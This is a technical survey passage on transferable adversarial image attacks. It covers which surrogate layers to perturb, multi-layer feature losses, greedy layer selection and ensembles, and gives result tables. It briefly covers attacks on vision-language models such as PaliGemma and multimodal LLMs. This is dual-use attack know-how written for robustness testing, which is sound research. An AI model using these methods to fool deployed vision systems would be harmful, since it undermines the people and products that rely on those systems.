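A tester who learned from MAE to attack the first layers would do very badly using DINO or AugReg as the surrogate, even though all three have the same architecture. Depth may not explain the whole gap, since Ban and Dong's attack uses one perturbation for every image, while the other two attacks compute a new one for each image. But that difference can't explain why the low-layer attack beats the layer-8 attack by 23 points on MAE. Zheng and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that MAE's later layers build their reconstruction from its shallow features, whereas DINO and AugReg depend more on how their deep features group images.

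With MAE as the surrogate, attacking low layers also worked better on other tasks. The distance attack on layer 8 reduced a detector's mean average precision from 51.5 to 45.8, while the low-layer attack reduced it to 35.7. For a segmentation network, overlap with the correct regions fell from 48.1% to 24.0% with the layer-8 attack and to 17.5% with the low-layer attack. Both targets had started from the MAE surrogate. In these tests, the surrogate's training was a better guide to which layer to attack than the target's task.

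Zheng and colleagues' attack chooses its layers as it runs instead of using a fixed depth. It first attacks layer 1 for three steps. If the similarity at that layer stays above 0.25, it attacks layers 4 to 12 together, keeps the four with the lowest similarity and restarts on those four. This requires access only to the surrogate, but the evidence for it comes from targets that share the surrogate's starting weights.

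Pulfer and colleagues attacked either the class token or the patch tokens at every layer of the smallest DINOv2 model, a 12-layer transformer. The targets were again a classification head and a segmentation head on the frozen encoder, with clean scores of 96.3% and 81.4%.

| Attacked layer | Class token: classification | Class token: segmentation | Patch tokens: classification | Patch tokens: segmentation |
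|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 51.5 | 49.9 | 38.8 |
| 2 | 51.5 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 45.4 |
| 3 | 27.1 | 30.5 | 18.7 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 32.2 | 34.0 | 43.4 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 89.8 | 64.3 | 72.6 | 50.1 |
| 6 | 91.1 | 63.9 | 60.7 | 42.6 |
| 7 | 82.4 | 61.2 | 38.5 | 32.5 |
| 8 | 64.1 | 44.0 | 9.8 | 27.3 |
| 9 | 38.5 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 6.3 | 23.1 |
| 11 | 6.2 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 14.1 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 19.1 | 0.1 | 11.5 |

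Attacks on the middle layers of this encoder work worst. Attacking the class token at layer 6 lowers the classifier's accuracy by only 5 points, while attacking it at layer 3 lowers it by 69. Attacks on the last layers do well, as expected, since both targets use those layers' output directly. The dip in the middle is harder to explain, and Pulfer and colleagues leave it unexplained. It appears for both tasks and both kinds of token, so it is unlikely to be noise. A sweep of only layers 1, 6 and 12 would have missed the second peak at layer 3, which is a good reason to test every layer of a small transformer.

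Hu and colleagues found a different pattern with CLIP. Attacking all the encoder's layers together was strongest, followed by attacking a middle layer for transformer surrogates and the last layer for convolutional ones. They point out that a system built on an encoder may take features from an earlier layer and skip the rest, so damage to the final features may never reach the output. Attaching one classifier to layer 6 and another to layer 12 of the same encoder would test this. If the best layer to attack depended on where the classifier was attached, the tester would need to know which layer the target takes its features from, as well as which encoder it uses.

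Matching depths between a convolutional network and a transformer is even more doubtful. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) trains a ResNet-50 surrogate to produce features more like those of a ViT-B. It aligns only their last layers, on the grounds that intermediate features differ too much between models, but it reports no layer sweep to support this choice.

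The best depth also differs between attacks on attention. In *Attention Hijacking* (2026), which manipulates a vision-language model's answers to different questions about an image, changing attention in early layers had the stronger effect. In Silva and colleagues' preliminary tests on vision encoders, attacking the last layer worked best. The first attack steers a model towards particular answers and the second only disrupts its features, so a tester can't assume the best depth for one will suit the other without running a new sweep.

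## Attacking several layers together

A tester can attack several layers together by adding up their losses and computing a single perturbation against the total. This lowers the risk of relying on a poor layer. But the layers share one pixel budget, so a layer that transfers badly can use up part of the budget that would have done more damage against another layer. The tester also has to choose a weight for each layer.

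### Losses at every depth

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, added feature distances to an ordinary output attack. Their attack maximises

L( f(x'), y ) + λ Σₗ ‖ T(fₗ(x')) − T(fₗ(x)) ‖ + η S(x' − x)

The first term is the output loss, with the surrogate's own prediction as y. The second sums the distances at the attacked layers. T takes the square root of each feature's size and keeps its sign, which reduces the influence of a few large values. Zhou and colleagues also scale every layer's features to between 0 and 1 so that no layer dominates. The last term, S, is larger when neighbouring pixels change in the same direction. It is included because a network's filters tend to average out fine noise.

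They ran the attack for five steps with a budget of 16. The table gives the average accuracy left on four other ImageNet classifiers.

| Surrogate | Basic iterative attack | Iterative attack with momentum | Feature distances added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 70.2 | 51.4 | 30.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 50.6 | 37.2 | 37.4 |
| VGG-16 | 25.3 | not reported | 27.1 |

The extra terms help a lot for Inception-v3, but they do no better than momentum alone for Inception-ResNet-v2 and don't help with VGG-16. Zhou and colleagues point out that the output loss has much larger gradients in VGG-16 than in deeper networks, so the attack needs less help from the intermediate layers. That can't fully explain the result, because their attack uses only the sign of the gradient.

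The method still requires choosing layers. Two of the surrogates were ResNets with too many layers to attack them all, so Zhou and colleagues selected late blocks in one and the first two stages in the other. The best value of the weight λ also depends on the target, since raising it strengthened the attack against normally trained networks but weakened it against adversarially trained ones. They compared the attack only with methods that don't use feature distances, so their results can't show whether attacking all layers together works better than attacking the best single one.

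Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, applied a loss after every non-linear step and left out the output loss. At each position in a clean feature map, they split the channels into those above the average for that position and those below it. The attack raises

log ‖a'_low‖ − log ‖a'_high‖

at every layer, so it weakens the features that were strong and strengthens those that were weak. If the values at one position are (4, 3, 1, 0), the loss starts at log(1/5), or −1.6. A dispersion attack would stop at (2, 2, 2, 2), where this loss is only 0. Reversing the pattern to (1, 0, 4, 3) would raise it to 1.6.

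They tested the attack on Show-and-Tell, a captioning system. Its encoder was initialized from the ImageNet Inception-v3 that they used as the surrogate, then trained for 2 million more steps at a lower learning rate. With a budget of 8, the attack reduced the captions' CIDEr score from 103.2 to 4.9, while an output attack reduced it to 48.0. Captions for pure white noise scored 2.8, so the attack removed nearly all the useful information. Pulfer and colleagues, in contrast, found weak transfer to fully fine-tuned classifiers. The attack may have transferred better here because the low learning rate kept the captioner's weights close to the surrogate's.

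The output attack may have done less damage because it often replaced the label with a similar one. On ResNet-152, the label predicted after an output attack had originally ranked 21st out of 1,000 on average, compared with 412th for the attack on all layers. A caption can still be roughly right if the encoder mistakes one breed of dog for another. But Ganeshan and colleagues compared their captioning results only with output attacks, so attacking a single well-chosen layer might have worked as well.

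### A greedy search for the best set

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, tested how much each extra layer adds. They extended the single-layer attack that combines an auxiliary classifier with a distance term. For a set of N layers, the attack maximises

Σₗ (1/N) [ g_t(a'ₗ) + η ‖a'ₗ − aₗ‖ / ‖aₗ‖ ] − γ H( f(x'), t )

Here aₗ and a'ₗ are the clean and perturbed feature maps at layer l, and g_t is that layer's estimate of the probability of the chosen wrong class t. H is the output loss, which falls as the surrogate's probability for class t rises. Setting γ to zero leaves a pure feature attack.

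They used a greedy search to choose the layers:

1. Attack each candidate layer on 200 held-out images and keep the one with the highest targeted success on another network.
2. Add each remaining layer to it in turn and keep the best pair.
3. Continue until further layers no longer help, which happened at five.

ResNet-50 had 14 candidate layers, and the search tested 60 sets of them, far fewer than the 2,002 possible sets of five. Because the search never removes a layer it has added, it can miss the best combination. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 each served as the test network for the other.

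| Order of selection | ResNet-50 (16 blocks) | DenseNet-121 (58 dense layers) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 36 |
| Second | 7 | 18 |
| Third | 9 | 28 |
| Fourth | 13 | 50 |
| Fifth | 6 | 16 |

Both searches started with a layer fairly late in the network. They then added the end of the second stage, a layer between those two, a later layer and finally an earlier one.

The main test used 15,000 images, each with five randomly chosen wrong classes, a budget of 16 and 10 steps. These are the results from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, in per cent:

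| Attacked layers | Error rate, features only | Targeted success, features only | Error rate, with output loss | Targeted success, with output loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.3 | 19.4 | 84.4 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 93.1 | 28.4 | 89.0 | 51.7 |
| 3 | 94.1 | 31.0 | 90.2 | 55.2 |
| 4 | 94.2 | 38.1 | 90.5 | 57.3 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 38.6 | 90.9 | 57.9 |

An output attack with momentum had an error rate of 44.7% and a targeted success rate of 3.0%. Most of the improvement in error rate therefore came from the first feature layer, and the other four added only 4 percentage points. For targeted success, one layer with the output loss did slightly better than five layers without it. A tester who wants a particular wrong class should try adding the output loss before searching for more layers.

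DenseNet-121 was also used to choose these layers, although on different images. The gains also appeared on networks not used in the search. Against VGG-16, targeted success rose from 13.6% with one layer to 31.0% with five and 43.5% with the output loss. Against MobileNetV2, it rose from 7.1% to 15.1% and then 22.9%.

The perturbations also give a better starting point when the tester can query the target. After 2,000 queries per image, targeted success against DenseNet-121 reached 92.9%, compared with 14.9% for a search guided by an output attack.

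Each added layer needs its own auxiliary classifier for every class, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes at five layers takes 5,000 classifiers. Inkawhich and colleagues didn't compare their chosen sets of layers with random or evenly spaced ones, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on the search.

### Why early and late layers can complement each other

To see what each addition changed, Inkawhich and colleagues again measured disruption, the rise in the auxiliary classifiers' estimates for the chosen class. The output attack caused high disruption only in the last few layers of the surrogate and very little anywhere in the target. Attacking one intermediate layer disrupted the middle of both networks, but disruption dropped sharply in the last few layers. The auxiliary classifiers could give the chosen class a probability close to 1 in the middle of a network that still didn't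 predict that class at its output.

The second layer in each set comes earlier in the network than the first, and adding it raised disruption in the early layers of both networks. Adding the fourth, the deepest in the set, raised disruption near the output. An early layer helps the perturbation resemble the chosen class sooner, and a late layer helps that resemblance reach the prediction.

The benefit of including a late layer is clearest in transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50. Without the output loss, targeted success was 20.4%, 22.3% and 22.2% with one, two and three layers, then rose to 43.7% when the 50th dense layer was added. With the output loss, adding that layer raised success only from 41.7% to 49.4%. The effects of the late layer and the output loss therefore seem to partly overlap.

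If the 50th layer were this useful from the start, a greedy search should have picked it sooner. Its benefit may depend on the layers already in the set, or the 200-image search may have underestimated it. A tester could check by attacking only the first and fourth layers.

The output loss increases disruption in the last layers of both networks, which fits its large effect on targeted success. Its influence is probably greater than its weight γ of 0.0001 suggests. The gradient of an auxiliary classifier's probability g with respect to its raw score is g(1 − g), which falls to about 0.0001 when g reaches 0.9999. Even a small output loss can therefore steer the next steps once the intermediate layers strongly favour the chosen class.

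Adding the output loss also changes the kind of error. With five layers and no output loss, 55.6% of the images ended up in a wrong class other than the chosen one. Adding the loss cut this to 33.0%, while the overall error rate fell only from 94.2% to 90.9%. The overall rate probably fell because the perturbation has to use part of its budget to reach one class, when almost any strong disturbance would have caused an error. Leaving out the output loss is therefore better for an untargeted test on these networks.

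### Different training data and label sets

Inkawhich and colleagues then trained networks on subsets of ImageNet. Sets A and B each have 15 broad classes. Ten class names appear in both sets, but the sets share no photographs. The birds in A include jays and magpies, while those in B include robins and chickadees. Set C has 20 broad classes. The surrogate is always ResNet-50 and the target is always DenseNet-121. Each cell gives the error rate followed by the targeted success rate.

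| Surrogate's data | Target's data | Output attack | One layer | Five layers | Five layers and output loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 37.8 / 11.7 | 67.7 / 45.8 | 76.5 / 61.9 | 77.0 / 63.1 |
| All of ImageNet | B | 16.4 / 3.3 | 38.6 / 21.0 | 59.2 / 45.5 | 48.8 / 36.3 |
| A | All of ImageNet | 29.2 / 0.9 | 53.8 / 6.9 | 58.8 / 12.2 | 59.3 / 12.6 |
| C | All of ImageNet | 35.3 / 2.7 | 75.8 / 14.1 | 80.5 / 22.4 | 81.1 / 23.9 |

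Attacking five layers beats attacking one in every row. The targeted rates can't be compared between rows with different label sets, partly because hitting a chosen class is easier with 15 classes than with 1,000. The scoring is also strict when the target model has all the ImageNet classes, because an attack aimed at "dog" succeeds only if that model predicts one of the few breeds in the surrogate's dog class.

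The output loss helps slightly when the surrogate has only broad classes, but it lowers both measures when a surrogate trained on all of ImageNet attacks a target trained on set B. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest the two networks' decision boundaries differ too much for the surrogate's boundary to be useful. This fits the idea that attacks near the output depend on the surrogate's labels. A tester who knows the label sets differ should run the attack both with and without the output loss.

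For the surrogates trained on A and B, retraining moved the best single layer to block 14, and the greedy search then added blocks 13, 15, 12 and 11. Attacking these five neighbouring late blocks together worked better than attacking block 14 alone. This complicates the account of early and late layers, because it shows that a set of layers doesn't have to span much of the network to help. Using neighbouring layers may simply make the perturbation less dependent on the details of any one of them.

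All these targets are convolutional classifiers applied to ImageNet photographs. The experiments test changes in training images and labels, but not whether the same sets of layers would work against a detector or a segmentation network.

### Adding layers or adding surrogates

Another way to make a perturbation less specific is to compute it on several surrogates, known as an ensemble. Inkawhich and colleagues compared their attack, which targets several layers of one surrogate, with an output attack on ensembles of up to five networks. Their attack gave higher error and targeted success rates in almost every case. The ensemble improved most when they added a network from the target's own family. For example, its success against VGG-16 rose sharply when they added VGG-19.

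This comparison favours the feature attack because the two methods differ in their loss as well as in what they combine. A fairer test would apply the same feature loss to five layers of one surrogate and to one layer in each of five surrogates.

Zhang and colleagues provide evidence for the second half of that test. They trained a generator with the cosine loss on one layer in each of VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. On CUB-200-2011, the bird dataset, this cut the accuracy of a classifier with a SENet154 backbone to 29.15%, compared with 52.99% for a generator trained on VGG-16 alone. But DenseNet-169 alone was nearly as effective, as the accuracies under attack show:

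| Target | VGG-16 only | DenseNet-169 only | All four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (SENet154) | 52.99 | 29.29 | 29.15 |
| Cars (SENet154) | 69.90 | 44.46 | 46.47 |
| Aircraft (SENet154) | 60.31 | 27.84 | 36.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.38 | 72.02 | 54.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.47 | 38.99 | 21.73 |
| STL-10 | 69.45 | 69.80 | 68.94 |
| SVHN | 90.44 | 86.12 | 85.85 |

DenseNet-169 is clearly better than the ensemble on aircraft, and the two perform almost identically on birds. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, DenseNet-169 is much weaker than VGG-16, and the ensemble is slightly better than both. The ensemble's main benefit is therefore that the tester doesn't have to know which surrogate suits the target, but Zhang and colleagues still had to choose a layer in each network.

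### Several layers against other tasks

Outside classification, the CLIP experiment by Hu and colleagues is still the most direct comparison of attacking one layer with attacking many. Attacking all the layers together worked best. The targets contained CLIP encoders, so the result supports attacking many layers when the tester knows the encoder but not which of its layers the system uses.

If the target uses the encoder's final features and its original weights, attacking more layers may add little. Pulfer and colleagues disrupted only the final features of the smallest DINOv2 model, which cut average precision on the easy version of an image-search test from 82.1% to 0.6%. A similar attack on PaliGemma's encoder lowered the model's CIDEr score for captions from 131.4 to 16.4.

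More recent work often combines layers with other changes. The 2026 attack by Wang, Ma and colleagues on multimodal language models, for example, also used five encoders. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) attacks only the encoder of the Segment Anything Model, a public segmentation system, and reports a 12.7% improvement over earlier methods against three categories of models built on it. The attack searches for weak regions that the encoder shares with those models, so the improvement isn't evidence for combining depths.

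Attacks on physical objects also use several levels. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) combines a loss on the model's predictions with disruption of deep features. It also describes HTCA, an adversarial camouflage method that disrupts spatial features at several depths and scales. The paper's reason for attacking features is that different networks often extract similar ones for the same visual task. This supports transfer between models that perform the same task, but the reasoning doesn't extend to transfer between tasks.

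To test cross-task transfer, a tester could run the greedy search with a public detector and a public segmentation network in the sandbox, then measure how well the chosen set of layers transfers to other models of both kinds. The tester should compare this set with the best single layer and with an evenly spaced set of the same size, using the same loss and budget for all three. If the evenly spaced set did as well as the one found by the search, the tester could skip the search for similar targets.
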